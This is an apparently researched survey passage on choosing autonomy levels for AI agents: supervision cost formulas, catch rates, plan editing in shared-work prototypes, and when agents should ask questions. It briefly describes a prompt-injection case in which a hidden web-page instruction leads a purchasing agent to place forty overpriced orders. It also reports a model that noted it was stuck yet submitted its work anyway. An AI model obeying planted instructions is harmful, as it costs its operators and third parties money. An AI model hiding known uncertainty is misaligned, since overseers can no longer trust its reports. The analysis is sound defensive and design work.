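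*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that whether a tool is worth using depends on how long its work takes to check compared with how long the work takes to do. A person can check every field an agent copies from a form and still save time, but checking work that is mostly judgement means thinking it through again, which can take almost as long as doing it. Review time also limits how much a better model can help. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, found that the gain from using a model shrinks once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the benchmark's figures to calculate that review alone would cap the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 3.6 times, even if the model never made a mistake.

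When a goal is unstated, there may be nothing to check the agent's work against. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a compelling logo, which needs repeated feedback from the person who will use it. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, Osmani (2026) would let an agent work alone on getting a web page to respond within one second, but not on "improving user experience". Level three is enough if a few answers would settle what the person wants, but level two is probably better if they only find out by working on the task.

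The need to build or maintain skill can justify more human involvement than the current task requires. Osmani recommends the least autonomous arrangement while a person is still forming their own judgement, and Ghanem warns that people who stop doing routine work lose the practice that makes them competent to intervene. Skill also makes later delegation easier. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

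### The cost per task

A simple formula combines most of these properties:

**cost per task = supervision time + error rate × (1 − catch rate) × damage**

Supervision time covers planning, answering questions and checking. The error rate is the share of tasks in which the agent makes an error, and the catch rate is the share of those errors that the supervisor stops, including any that an answer or a change of plan prevents. Damage is the harm from an uncaught error, measured here in minutes of someone's time. The formula corresponds to the two cost terms in Zou and colleagues' measure of utility.

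The following figures are invented for illustration. An agent errs in 10% of tasks. Full autonomy needs no supervision. Level three takes 5 minutes of a person's time and catches 60% of errors, and level two takes 20 minutes and catches 85%.

| Error rate | Damage per uncaught error | Full autonomy | Level three | Level two | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 minutes | 3 | 6.2 | 20.5 | Full autonomy |
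| 10% | 300 minutes | 30 | 17 | 24.5 | Level three |
| 10% | 3,000 minutes | 300 | 125 | 65 | Level two |
| 1% | 3,000 minutes | 30 | 17 | 24.5 | Level three |

At a 10% error rate, full autonomy takes the least time overall if each error loses less than about 83 minutes, and level two does if each error loses more than 600. Level three takes the least time in between. The second and fourth rows are identical because only the product of the error rate and the damage per error matters, so reducing either one to a tenth justifies the same change of level.

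A shortcut for comparing two arrangements is Lijo's *break-even defect cost*, which is the time one arrangement saves divided by the extra errors it lets through. Moving from level two to level three saves 15 minutes per task and lets through 2.5 more errors per hundred tasks. Dividing 15 by 0.025 gives 600 minutes, the threshold above. Someone who can't estimate the cost of an error exactly can often still say whether it is more or less than ten hours.

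The result is very sensitive to the catch rate. Suppose the error rate is 10% and the damage 3,000 minutes, but level two catches only 13.6% of errors, the share of paid testers who refused a dangerous command in a trial that Willison describes. The expected loss per task, counting both supervision and damage, is then 279 minutes at level two, against 300 with no supervision. The person spends 20 minutes on every task to prevent 41 minutes of expected damage. At level three the expected loss would be 125 minutes if it still caught 60% of errors, and level two would have to catch at least 65% to match that. A developer who cannot measure the catch rate doesn't know whether level two's extra 15 minutes of supervision are worthwhile.

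*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of computer code is already no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and it delays releases, while automated reviewers leave fewer and fewer defects for a person to find. This may well be true of much routine code. But the value of review depends on how much damage an error would do, which the paper treats as roughly the same everywhere. In the example, with 3,000 minutes at stake, the error rate would have to fall below about 0.28% before full autonomy took less time on average than level three.

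### Putting numbers in

The example treats each catch rate as fixed, although a supervisor can raise it by checking for longer. Lijo borrows a model from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. If κ is 5 minutes, a supervisor catches 63% of errors in 5 minutes and 98% in 20. The first few minutes are the most valuable, and at some point the benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time.

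If an error takes 10 minutes to repair when the supervisor finds it and loses 600 minutes when it gets through, checking saves time only if the agent errs in more than about 0.85% of tasks. Above that rate, a supervisor who minimises total time lets errors through in about 0.85% of tasks however good the agent is, because they check less as the agent improves. In this model, improving the agent makes the work faster but does not improve its quality until checking is no longer worthwhile, whereas making errors easier to find improves quality straight away.

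With the same numbers, overestimating the agent loses more time than underestimating it. A supervisor who thinks the agent errs a tenth as often as it really does saves about 12 minutes of visible time per task but loses 33.5 minutes in total, provided that the true error rate is above about 8.5%. Underestimating the agent by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this by having an AI reviewer check AI-written financial briefs. When he understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used only one model following explicit costs, so it supports the arithmetic better than it predicts how people behave.

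It also takes many checks to establish that an agent is good enough to leave unsupervised. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 consecutive drafts without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a figure of about 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Both calculations assume that cases are independent, so a thousand invoices from one supplier's template are much weaker evidence than a thousand from different suppliers.

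### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the supervisor's time but not delay. A five-minute consultation can hold up the work for an afternoon if the supervisor is in a meeting. Some tasks, such as stopping an attack on a computer network, can't wait at all. When a decision can't wait for competent review, Ghanem's two options are to let the agent act within limits that a person set beforehand or not to automate the action.

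*Correlated errors* make supervision look better than it is. The tasks on which an agent fails are often the ones where its mistakes are hard to see. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and a supervisor misses 5% of the mistakes in them. The other half are hard, with an error rate of 18%, and the supervisor misses 25%. On average the agent errs in 10% of tasks and the supervisor misses 15% of mistakes, which suggests that 1.5% of tasks end with an uncaught error. The true figure is 2.3%. If each uncaught error does 3,000 minutes of damage, the difference raises the expected total time for level two from 65 minutes per task to 89. Ghanem writes the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The formula still works if the catch rate is measured on the agent's own errors, but not if it is measured on mistakes planted for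 a test, so Ghanem proposes comparing the two rates. He also notes that people who read the machine's verdict before forming their own view become more likely to share its mistakes.

Errors can also repeat, and they can harm third parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone reviews them. A clerk who misread the page would probably have made one bad order. The manufacturer overpays, but the rival also loses sales, which the manufacturer's calculation doesn't include.

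The book models repetition by making the harm per unreviewed action grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. The best share is then often between none and all. The agent should take about 78% of its actions without review if the basic harm of an unreviewed action is 30% of the cost of reviewing it, but only about 8% if the harm is 80% of that cost. These results assume that review catches everything, and according to the book, nobody has measured the harm or how fast errors spread in a real deployment.

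An average also hides rare catastrophes. A damage of 3,000 minutes might mean that every uncaught error does 50 hours of damage, or that one in a thousand does 50,000 hours and the rest do none. The formula treats these cases alike, although the second could ruin a small firm. *GDPval* acknowledges the same limitation. In Liu and colleagues' risk rubric, a single top score overrides the average, so a decision-support agent that averages 1.42 on a scale from 1 to 3 still falls into the highest tier because it handles regulated data. This rule is sensible, but it depends on accurate scores. Their example of an agent for purchases and payments gets the lowest score for both irreversibility and authority to act, and is placed in the middle tier.

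*Accountability* can't be measured in minutes. The law may require a human decision however much time it takes, as European data protection law does for some decisions with legal effects on a person. Ghanem argues that under present rules a named person or organisation must answer for a system, own its specification and be able to stop it. These duties don't require someone to approve every action. A company should apply the legal requirements first, then use the formula to choose among the levels that remain.

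### Rules based on checking and undoing

Few teams know their error and catch rates, and practitioners' guides from 2026 mostly don't rely on them. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, written for the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) asks whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | The agent runs by itself | The agent does the work, with a safety check before it takes effect |
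| **Hard to check** | The agent produces drafts and a person evaluates them | The person does the work with the agent's help |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the top-left cell is roughly level five and the top-right roughly level four. The bottom-left is level two or three, and the bottom-right is close to level one. So under this rule, partial autonomy is mainly for work that needs a person's taste or judgement but stays in draft until they accept it.

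The formula and Yoon's table give different answers for work that is hard to check but "cheap to undo". With damage set at 30 minutes, the formula favours full autonomy, whereas Yoon keeps a person involved. Yoon's answer is safer if "cheap to undo" describes only the repair, since an error that nobody notices can keep doing damage. Osmani covers this by asking how quickly anyone will know that the agent is wrong, as well as how cleanly they can undo its work and what would prove it right.

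They also disagree about whether the agent's reliability matters. Yoon says the right level has "nothing to do with the model" and depends entirely on the task, but in the worked example, an agent with a tenth of the error rate moved the best choice from level two to level three. Yoon's rule is still a reasonable default for a team that hasn't checked several hundred results, because the team can't yet show that its agent is reliable. Once it has evidence of that reliability, the rule becomes too cautious.

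*Separating Capability from Permission* describes a case in which the two approaches agree. An agent that advises on equipment for wells could technically do more, but its operators let it only analyse reports and make recommendations. Nobody can check its answers against an independent source, or undo a wrong choice of size once the equipment is underground.

Ghanem's framework also considers whether an adversary can shape what the agent reads, which the simple rules miss. His highest level requires a fast automatic undo, minor consequences, an independent check and little exposure to adversaries. The purchasing agent would not meet the last requirement even if it had never made a mistake of its own.

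### Different levels within one job

The steps within most jobs are very different, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails designed to steal passwords. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently destroy a legitimate message.

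The formula can show how much time a split saves. In another invented example, the agent makes a search error in 8% of jobs, which loses 30 minutes, and a wrong deletion in 2%, which loses 3,000. With the supervision times and catch rates of the earlier example, supervision and errors together take an average of about 62 minutes per job at full autonomy, 30 at level three and 29 at level two. If the agent searches alone and a person works through the deletions with it for 8 minutes, catching 85% of the wrong ones, the total falls to about 19 minutes.

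The saving depends on the person understanding the messages without having taken part in the search. If the person catches fewer than about 68% of the wrong deletions, using level two for the whole job is cheaper. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) noted more generally that automating a function changes the work left to the person and can create new demands for coordination.

Changing the action may be better than supervising it. If the agent moves suspect messages to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, a mistake might waste 60 minutes instead of 3,000. The expected loss for the whole job at full autonomy would then be under 4 minutes, less than the time any supervision would take. This works only if the owner of a missing message notices within 30 days.

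Software teams already split work along these lines. A PostHog engineer changed an assumption built into all the company's feature flags, which switch parts of its product on and off for customers. He did the risky central migration by hand, while agents added the new logic to the code libraries for individual programming languages. Similarly, according to Osmani, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, while the agent made about 80% of the execution decisions.

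A split needs boundaries that software can enforce. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, suggests defining them by type of action, scope and value. An agent might edit configuration files but not delete them, work on test systems but not live ones, and approve expenses only up to $1,000. He recommends technical controls that block anything beyond these limits, because a written policy does little if the agent still has access.

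*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also takes account of where an instruction came from. Its example policy covers seven kinds of action at six monetary values, once for instructions from the agent's owner and once for instructions the agent found in material it was reading. Of the 84 combinations, the agent may carry out 7 alone, must send 42 to a person and may not carry out the other 35. The agent may read and draft without approval when the owner asks, but an instruction from a web page can never trigger a payment. Because the policy sends half the combinations to a person, it could create a long queue, so a company that adopts it has to count its reviewers before setting the thresholds.

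## Planning and dividing the work with a level-two agent

When an agent does some steps of a job alone and shares others with a person, both need a record of who is doing what and how far the work has got. At level two, this record is usually the plan, which has to stay accurate as the person edits it, takes over a step or hands one back.

Researchers have built several agents that share work with a person. Most ran on models from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Their problems with passing work back and forth are less dated, because many arose when the software didn't store or show needed information.

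### Drafting and editing the plan

Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, asks a question if the request is unclear and then drafts a plan as a list of steps (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent responsible. If the user wants a spreadsheet of recent papers, for example, the Orchestrator assigns the search to a web agent and the file to a coding agent. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a message or have the Orchestrator draft the plan again. The agents start on the steps only after the user accepts the plan.

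Plain sentences make a plan easy to check, but they limit what it can express. Magentic-UI's plans can't branch or run two steps at once. A plan in the form of a computer program could do both, but many users couldn't read it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a compromise, a prototype called AMBIPOM that draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a sub-task with its inputs and outputs, and the lines between boxes show which sub-task needs which result.

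Editing is most useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't. An agent might reasonably plan to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, while its user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one. Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, and at least seven edited its plans, usually to add preferences. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't adopt their changes, possibly because the agent responsible for a step can take several actions and change course without going back to the Orchestrator. When that happens, the plan on the screen no longer matches the work. Magentic-UI lists the actions under each step, so users can at least find the difference.

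An edit can also make the rest of the plan stale. Cocoa, a document editor with a built-in agent for scientific researchers, tries to detect this and replace the affected steps (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024). For example, a plan might find a few papers and then search for related ones. If the researcher changes the first step to list prominent authors, the second has no papers to start from, so Cocoa replaces it. Cocoa made such replacements 14 times in a laboratory study in which 16 researchers completed 86 steps. Some of the researchers wanted the old steps back because the results were still useful, so storing every version of a plan is safer than overwriting it.

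### When editing makes a plan worse

People can also make a good plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation, and the model's plan was correct for three and flawed for the other three. One group left everything to the assistant, a second could edit its plan, a third checked each action as the assistant proposed it, and a fourth did both. The table gives the share of people in each group whose task ended correctly.

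| Task | Model's plan | No involvement | Edited the plan | Checked each action | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
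| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Only a few of these differences are large enough to rule out chance. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange task, where the plan had put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed the second transaction unless someone split the step, and few people did. Editing hurt results on the alarm task, where the plan needed no changes. Checking each action helped with the trip task, because the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and an attentive person could correct it. Even with top-rated plans, about a third of the tasks failed.

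He and his co-authors also asked people whether they trusted each plan. Only 3% to 27% of each group gave the right answer for the flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% for the correct ones. People seem to have trusted nearly every plan, so they were right when the plan was good. Neither editing nor checking made their trust more accurate. He and his co-authors suspect the plans were convincing because they had a clear structure and covered most of the request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

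The involvement also took time. The researchers paid the group that did both for an extra ten minutes on a half-hour study, or more than a minute and a half per task. At face value, with the extra time, the group completed two more tasks in every hundred. Longer plans take longer to edit, and Mozannar and colleagues, whose typical plan in most tests had only two steps, warn that the effort may become too great as the number of steps grows.

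A current model would probably write fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5-turbo, so more of people's edits would be to plans that were already sound. The six tasks provide little evidence about edits that add a preference or a missing fact, because the instructions already contained most of what the assistant needed.

The experiment also did not let anyone change the plan once the assistant started work, so a person who noticed the missing transaction at that point could not add a step. Magentic-UI and Cocoa both allow changes to the plan during the work. Researchers using Cocoa often changed the plan because of the results of an early step, which they could not have known at the start.

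### Dividing the steps

Each step in Cocoa has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher, and a symbol that shows whether it is waiting, running, finished or in need of input. When the agent reaches a step that belongs to the researcher, it stops and highlights the step. Cocoa stores the result of every step separately so that the researcher can correct it. If a search returns an irrelevant paper, the researcher can delete it from the list, and the later steps use the corrected list. Because later steps depend on earlier results, Cocoa doesn't let anyone run steps out of order.

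The researcher can run one step at a time or let the agent continue until it reaches a step not assigned to it. Many people in the laboratory study preferred single steps, which let them catch an error before the agent built on it. Two preferred to let the agent continue while they read its earlier results. This saved time unless those results needed correction, in which case the agent had to repeat the steps that followed. Letting the agent run ahead therefore makes sense when corrections are rare and steps are quick to repeat.

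How people divide the work may depend on how long they have used the agent. In the laboratory, most researchers assigned every step to the agent, partly from curiosity and partly because they didn't have time to do steps themselves. Seven of them then volunteered to use Cocoa for a week on real projects, and they kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, strategic decisions and writing arguments. One often kept the last step because it involved the project's main innovation and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Seven volunteers are very few, but the change suggests that a short trial can overstate how much work people want to hand over.

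The same laboratory study compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same agent. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily people could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ reliably. People spent 15% of the session changing the agent's results in Cocoa, compared with 3% in the chat. They also spent less time just reading the results in Cocoa. Feng and colleagues have good evidence that people felt more in control and did more of the work, but not that the research improved. They also can't separate the effect of the editable plan from that of the separate steps, because the chat had neither.

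Magentic-UI can also assign steps to its user, but its Orchestrator is instructed to try the other agents first and ask the user only when it needs clarification or is stuck. In this respect Magentic-UI resembles a level-four agent, although the user can edit the plan and take over the browser.

### Working on the same material

An agent that edits a document at the same time as its user needs to know who changed what, as Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*. They built an agent that works in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps, on the same canvas as its user. The user sees each element appear and can edit the canvas at any moment.

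The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than those behind the other systems' main results. It compared the canvas before and after each of its actions, but it didn't separate its own changes from the user's. When ten professional designers tried it, it sometimes misread their edits or reversed them, and the designers who experienced this stopped intervening. A better model wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem, since the software didn't record the information the model needed.

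The second version, CLEO, separately records what the agent and the user did during a task. It also checks what the user changed while the agent was inactive. It revises its plan only when the user's edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers made 255 requests to CLEO, and in 34% of them they worked on the design alongside the agent. For example, they adjusted an element while the agent was working on it, or finished a sub-task it hadn't reached yet. When a user finishes a sub-task, the agent has to remove it from its plan to avoid repeating the work.

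CLEO's users were more willing to intervene than the first group, but the two studies used different designers and tasks, so Son and colleagues can't say how much of the change came from the better records. They report how designers behaved, not whether the finished pages were better.

Working in parallel also makes it harder to stay informed. The designers turned to other work during 69% of requests and watched the agent during 70%, often doing both during the same request. In 30% they left it alone throughout. Those who didn't yet know what the agent could do tended to watch from start to finish. Besides catching errors, some designers who watched got new ideas from the half-finished work, or realised what they wanted only when they saw the agent do something else. A person who looks only at the end misses these chances, even if the agent becomes more accurate.

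Magentic-UI's users had three tasks running at once. Several said they would want to use it this way, and one remarked that watching all the time "defeats the whole purpose". Two found it hard to work out what had happened when they returned to a task, but others managed using the agent's summaries. Four asked for a way to change a step the agent had already completed and run the task again from there. To allow this, the software has to save the state of the work after each step as well as a list of what the agent did.

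### Taking over and handing back

CowPilot, a browser extension, has no shared plan. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CowPilot* that the agent highlights what it is about to click or type, gives its reason and waits up to five seconds before going ahead, unless the user stops it. An average task has about six agent steps, so the pauses add at most half a minute, but the user has to keep watching to stop an action in time.

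When the user takes over, CowPilot records clicks, typing and scrolling. Much of this has nothing to do with the task, so a language model filters it out and translates the rest into the kinds of action the agent uses. When the user presses "resume", the agent reads a single history of its own actions and the user's. Without that history, it might repeat something the user had just done or go back to the page where it had got stuck.

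Magentic-UI hands over its browser as soon as the user intervenes, and reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes. This is simpler to build than automatic recording, and the user can give reasons that a record of clicks would not show. However, if the user forgets to mention something, the agent may continue with outdated information. The two methods work well together because the software can record what changed and the user can explain why.

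Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of common kinds of website. The human users were three of the paper's authors.

| | Agent alone | Person alone | Together | Steps by the person when together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 89% | 95% | 1.1 of 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model | 4% | 89% | 81% | 4.2 of 8.9 |

The six-point lead over a person working alone is less than two tasks out of 27, and the users presumably knew the system well. The saving in steps is more convincing, since a person alone needed about ten, but Huq and colleagues counted only the steps people took, not the time they spent watching the agent. With the smaller model, the person did nearly half the steps and the pair still succeeded less often than the person alone, so a weak agent can lower the success rate even when the person can take over.

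Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files or code, using language models to simulate users. The agents, which used GPT-4o, solved 30.3% of the tasks alone. With a simulated user based on a stronger model, o4-mini, they solved 42.6%. With a simulated user based on GPT-4o that had notes on how a person had solved each task, they solved 51.9%, even though they asked it for help in only 10% of tasks.

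Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that a little human help can improve results a lot, and as a lower bound, since real users can step in without being asked. The result calls for more caution, because whenever the agents failed to produce a final answer, the simulated user gave one instead. The user with notes, which often contained the answer, did this in 18% of tasks, so these substitutions could account for up to 18 of the 22 percentage points gained. A simulated user also checks every plan equally carefully, however many it has already read. The researchers collected opinions and observations from 12 real people who tried Magentic-UI, but didn't measure whether they got more done.

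### Changing things by hand or by message

The main practical difference between the levels is that users can edit directly at level two, while at level three they may have to ask for changes by message. A system can also offer both and let people choose.

Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory used one such system, AMBIPOM, to repair plans. They found direct edits precise but laborious. Sending the model a message about the whole plan took little effort, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" because the model might break something else. Most people combined the two, sending a message for a broad change and then fixing details by hand. Even in their messages, they usually chose the solution themselves. Of the 178 messages, 169 told the model exactly what to do, and only nine described a fault and left the fix to the model. Participants checked less carefully towards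 the end of the sessions, some of which lasted nearly three hours.

He, Kim and their co-authors then measured how well a model follows such messages, using 1,150 deliberately damaged plans and no human users. Letting the model rewrite only the selected part of a plan kept the other steps intact but often produced a plan that did not work. On arithmetic problems, 84% of the repaired plans gave the right answer when the model rewrote everything, compared with 55% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part, and 66% when it saw the whole plan but rewrote only that part.

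Rewriting the whole plan was also less risky than the users feared. For each kind of repair, the model left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average. However, the test messages named the exact step to change, and a hurried user might be much vaguer. The software can reduce the risk by listing what changed after each message, as AMBIPOM does, so that the user doesn't have to reread the whole plan.

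Direct edits have the opposite weakness. They show the result clearly but not how widely to apply it. A designer who widens the gap between two buttons may want the same gap everywhere on the page or only there. Designers in the CLEO study preferred to adjust spacing and alignment by hand because these were tedious to put into words, and to speak when they could point to an example. The agent therefore gets the least explanation for the changes that are hardest to describe. It can apply the edit narrowly and risk leaving the page inconsistent, apply it widely and risk undoing something the designer wanted, or stop and ask.

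## Deciding when a level-three agent should ask

An agent that can't tell how widely to apply a designer's edit has to guess or ask. Level-three agents face this choice throughout a job, because they lead the work while the person holds some of the knowledge it depends on. A needless question wastes a little of the person's time, but a wrong guess can waste far more if the agent builds everything that follows on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a table for a quarterly report before it discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters. The agent could have avoided the wasted work by asking one question at the second step.

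### Weighing a question against a guess

The usual way to decide whether an agent should ask is to compare the expected value of each option, a method that predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email its user opened and could put a meeting in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then did nothing, asked, or filled in the appointment, whichever had the highest expected value. This meant it did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in between, and acted when it was high. The two thresholds depended on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the probability would need to be higher before LookOut opened one.

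An agent in the middle of a job can rarely do nothing, which leaves guessing or asking. Suppose its best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs W minutes and a question costs q minutes. Guessing then costs (1 − p) × W on average, and asking costs q if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

**(1 − p) × W > q**

or, equivalently, when p is below 1 − q/W. If a wrong guess costs 60 minutes and a question costs 3, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%. At 90% confidence, for instance, guessing costs 6 minutes on average, twice as much as the question.

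People sometimes give wrong answers too. If 2% of answers are wrong, and following a wrong answer also wastes 60 minutes, asking takes 3 + 0.02 × 60 = 4.2 minutes on average and the threshold falls to 93%. The table shows the same calculation for smaller and larger stakes.

| Cost of a wrong guess | Ask below this confidence if answers are always right | Ask below this confidence if 2% of answers are wrong |
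|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 50% | 48% |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 93% |
| 600 minutes | 99.5% | 97.5% |

The last column stays below 98% however high the stakes are, because an agent gains nothing by asking someone who is wrong more often than it is. This matters mostly for questions of fact, since users are rarely less reliable than the agent about their own preferences, although they may change their minds.

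*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to language models and to choices with more than two options. The model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the likely replies and estimates how much better its best action would be once it had an answer. It asks the most valuable question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the agent is.

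They compared this method with simpler ones, including a fixed confidence threshold, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. A fixed threshold needs new tuning whenever the stakes change. In one test, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so no single threshold could suit both.

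The rule works only if the agent's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right in about 95% of the cases where it is 95% sure. Suppose a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, asking takes 3, and the answers are reliable. An agent that is 97% sure but right only 80% of the time will guess, wasting 12 minutes on average when asking would have taken 3. An agent that is 80% sure but right 97% of the time will ask, taking 3 minutes when guessing would have wasted 1.8 on average. In these examples, overconfidence loses 9 minutes per decision and underconfidence only 1.2. Dong and colleagues' method relies on the model's own stated probabilities, so it inherits any overconfidence in them.

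### Early and late questions

An answer usually helps less if the agent has already done work that the answer contradicts. To measure this, Gulati and colleagues removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point in the run, without letting the agent ask. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never missing | Supplied at 10% of the run | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
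|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (short tool-use tasks): goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas: input data | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair): goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraints | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

In the tool-use tasks, which take only 6 to 20 actions, about three-quarters of the benefit of learning the goal disappeared between the 10% and 30% points. The benefit lasted much longer in code repair, where even information supplied at the 90% point was better than none. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that information supplied after the middle of a run is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 31 pairs of task and model, so small differences mean little. In a third set of tasks, simulated office work, agents failed so often that timing hardly mattered.

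An agent often can't tell what information is missing until it has looked around, so it can't rely on asking everything at the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated human. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent should probably begin with actions that don't commit it to anything, such as reading files, and ask before it does work that depends on a guess.

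The best moment to ask also depends on the person. LookOut's users wanted time to read an email before the program offered to schedule anything, and more time if the email was long. Horvitz had LookOut wait, and it could learn how long to wait from its user's behavior. An agent that runs for hours could save a question until the person is free, provided it has other work that doesn't depend on the answer.

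### Whether agents notice what is missing

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks with 1,131 information gaps, usually three to five per task. One task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The answers aren't in any file the agent can read, and there are too many possibilities to guess, so an agent can hardly pass without asking about every gap. In spring 2026, leading models completed 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

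Trinh and colleagues also score the agent's questions. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that address a real gap. Their Ask-F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. If an agent asks 50 questions that cover 80% of the gaps, but only 8% of the questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in database tasks and 27% in programming tasks, and usually went ahead on a false belief. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps but didn't always act on them. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classified as alignment problems, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better calibration would not fix those failures, because the model had already identified its uncertainty.

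Scores have since risen sharply. By December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. The leaders are now in the range that the spring models reached with full information. Some of the rise may have causes other than better asking, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 24% in the paper and 38% on the leaderboard. Developers could also train on the two-thirds of the tasks that are public. But the gap between 38% and 80% is large enough that the newer models are very likely better at asking, at least in tasks like these. Newer models don't always score higher, though. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35%, below Claude Opus 4.7's 42%.

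The software around the model, often called a harness, also affects whether it asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents in May 2026 and found that they seldom used their built-in question tools, in some cases because the harness discouraged questions once coding had begun. Adding a new question tool and strongly worded instructions to ask raised the share of tasks in which OpenAI's Codex asked a question from 7% to 53%. For Claude Code, the best such changes raised that share only from 3% to 15%.

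Claude Code benefited from being told not to infer answers from the existing code. This instruction does no harm on HiL-Bench, because the code there never contains the answer. In an ordinary project the code often does contain it, so the same instruction would produce many needless questions.

Agents also notice some kinds of gaps much more readily than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses on 48 tasks with different information removed. The researchers checked separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it followed the task's rules, such as which files it may read. Nobody answered the agents' questions. For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result from the same task with full instructions.

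| Missing information | Finished the work | Kept to the rules | Both | Both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
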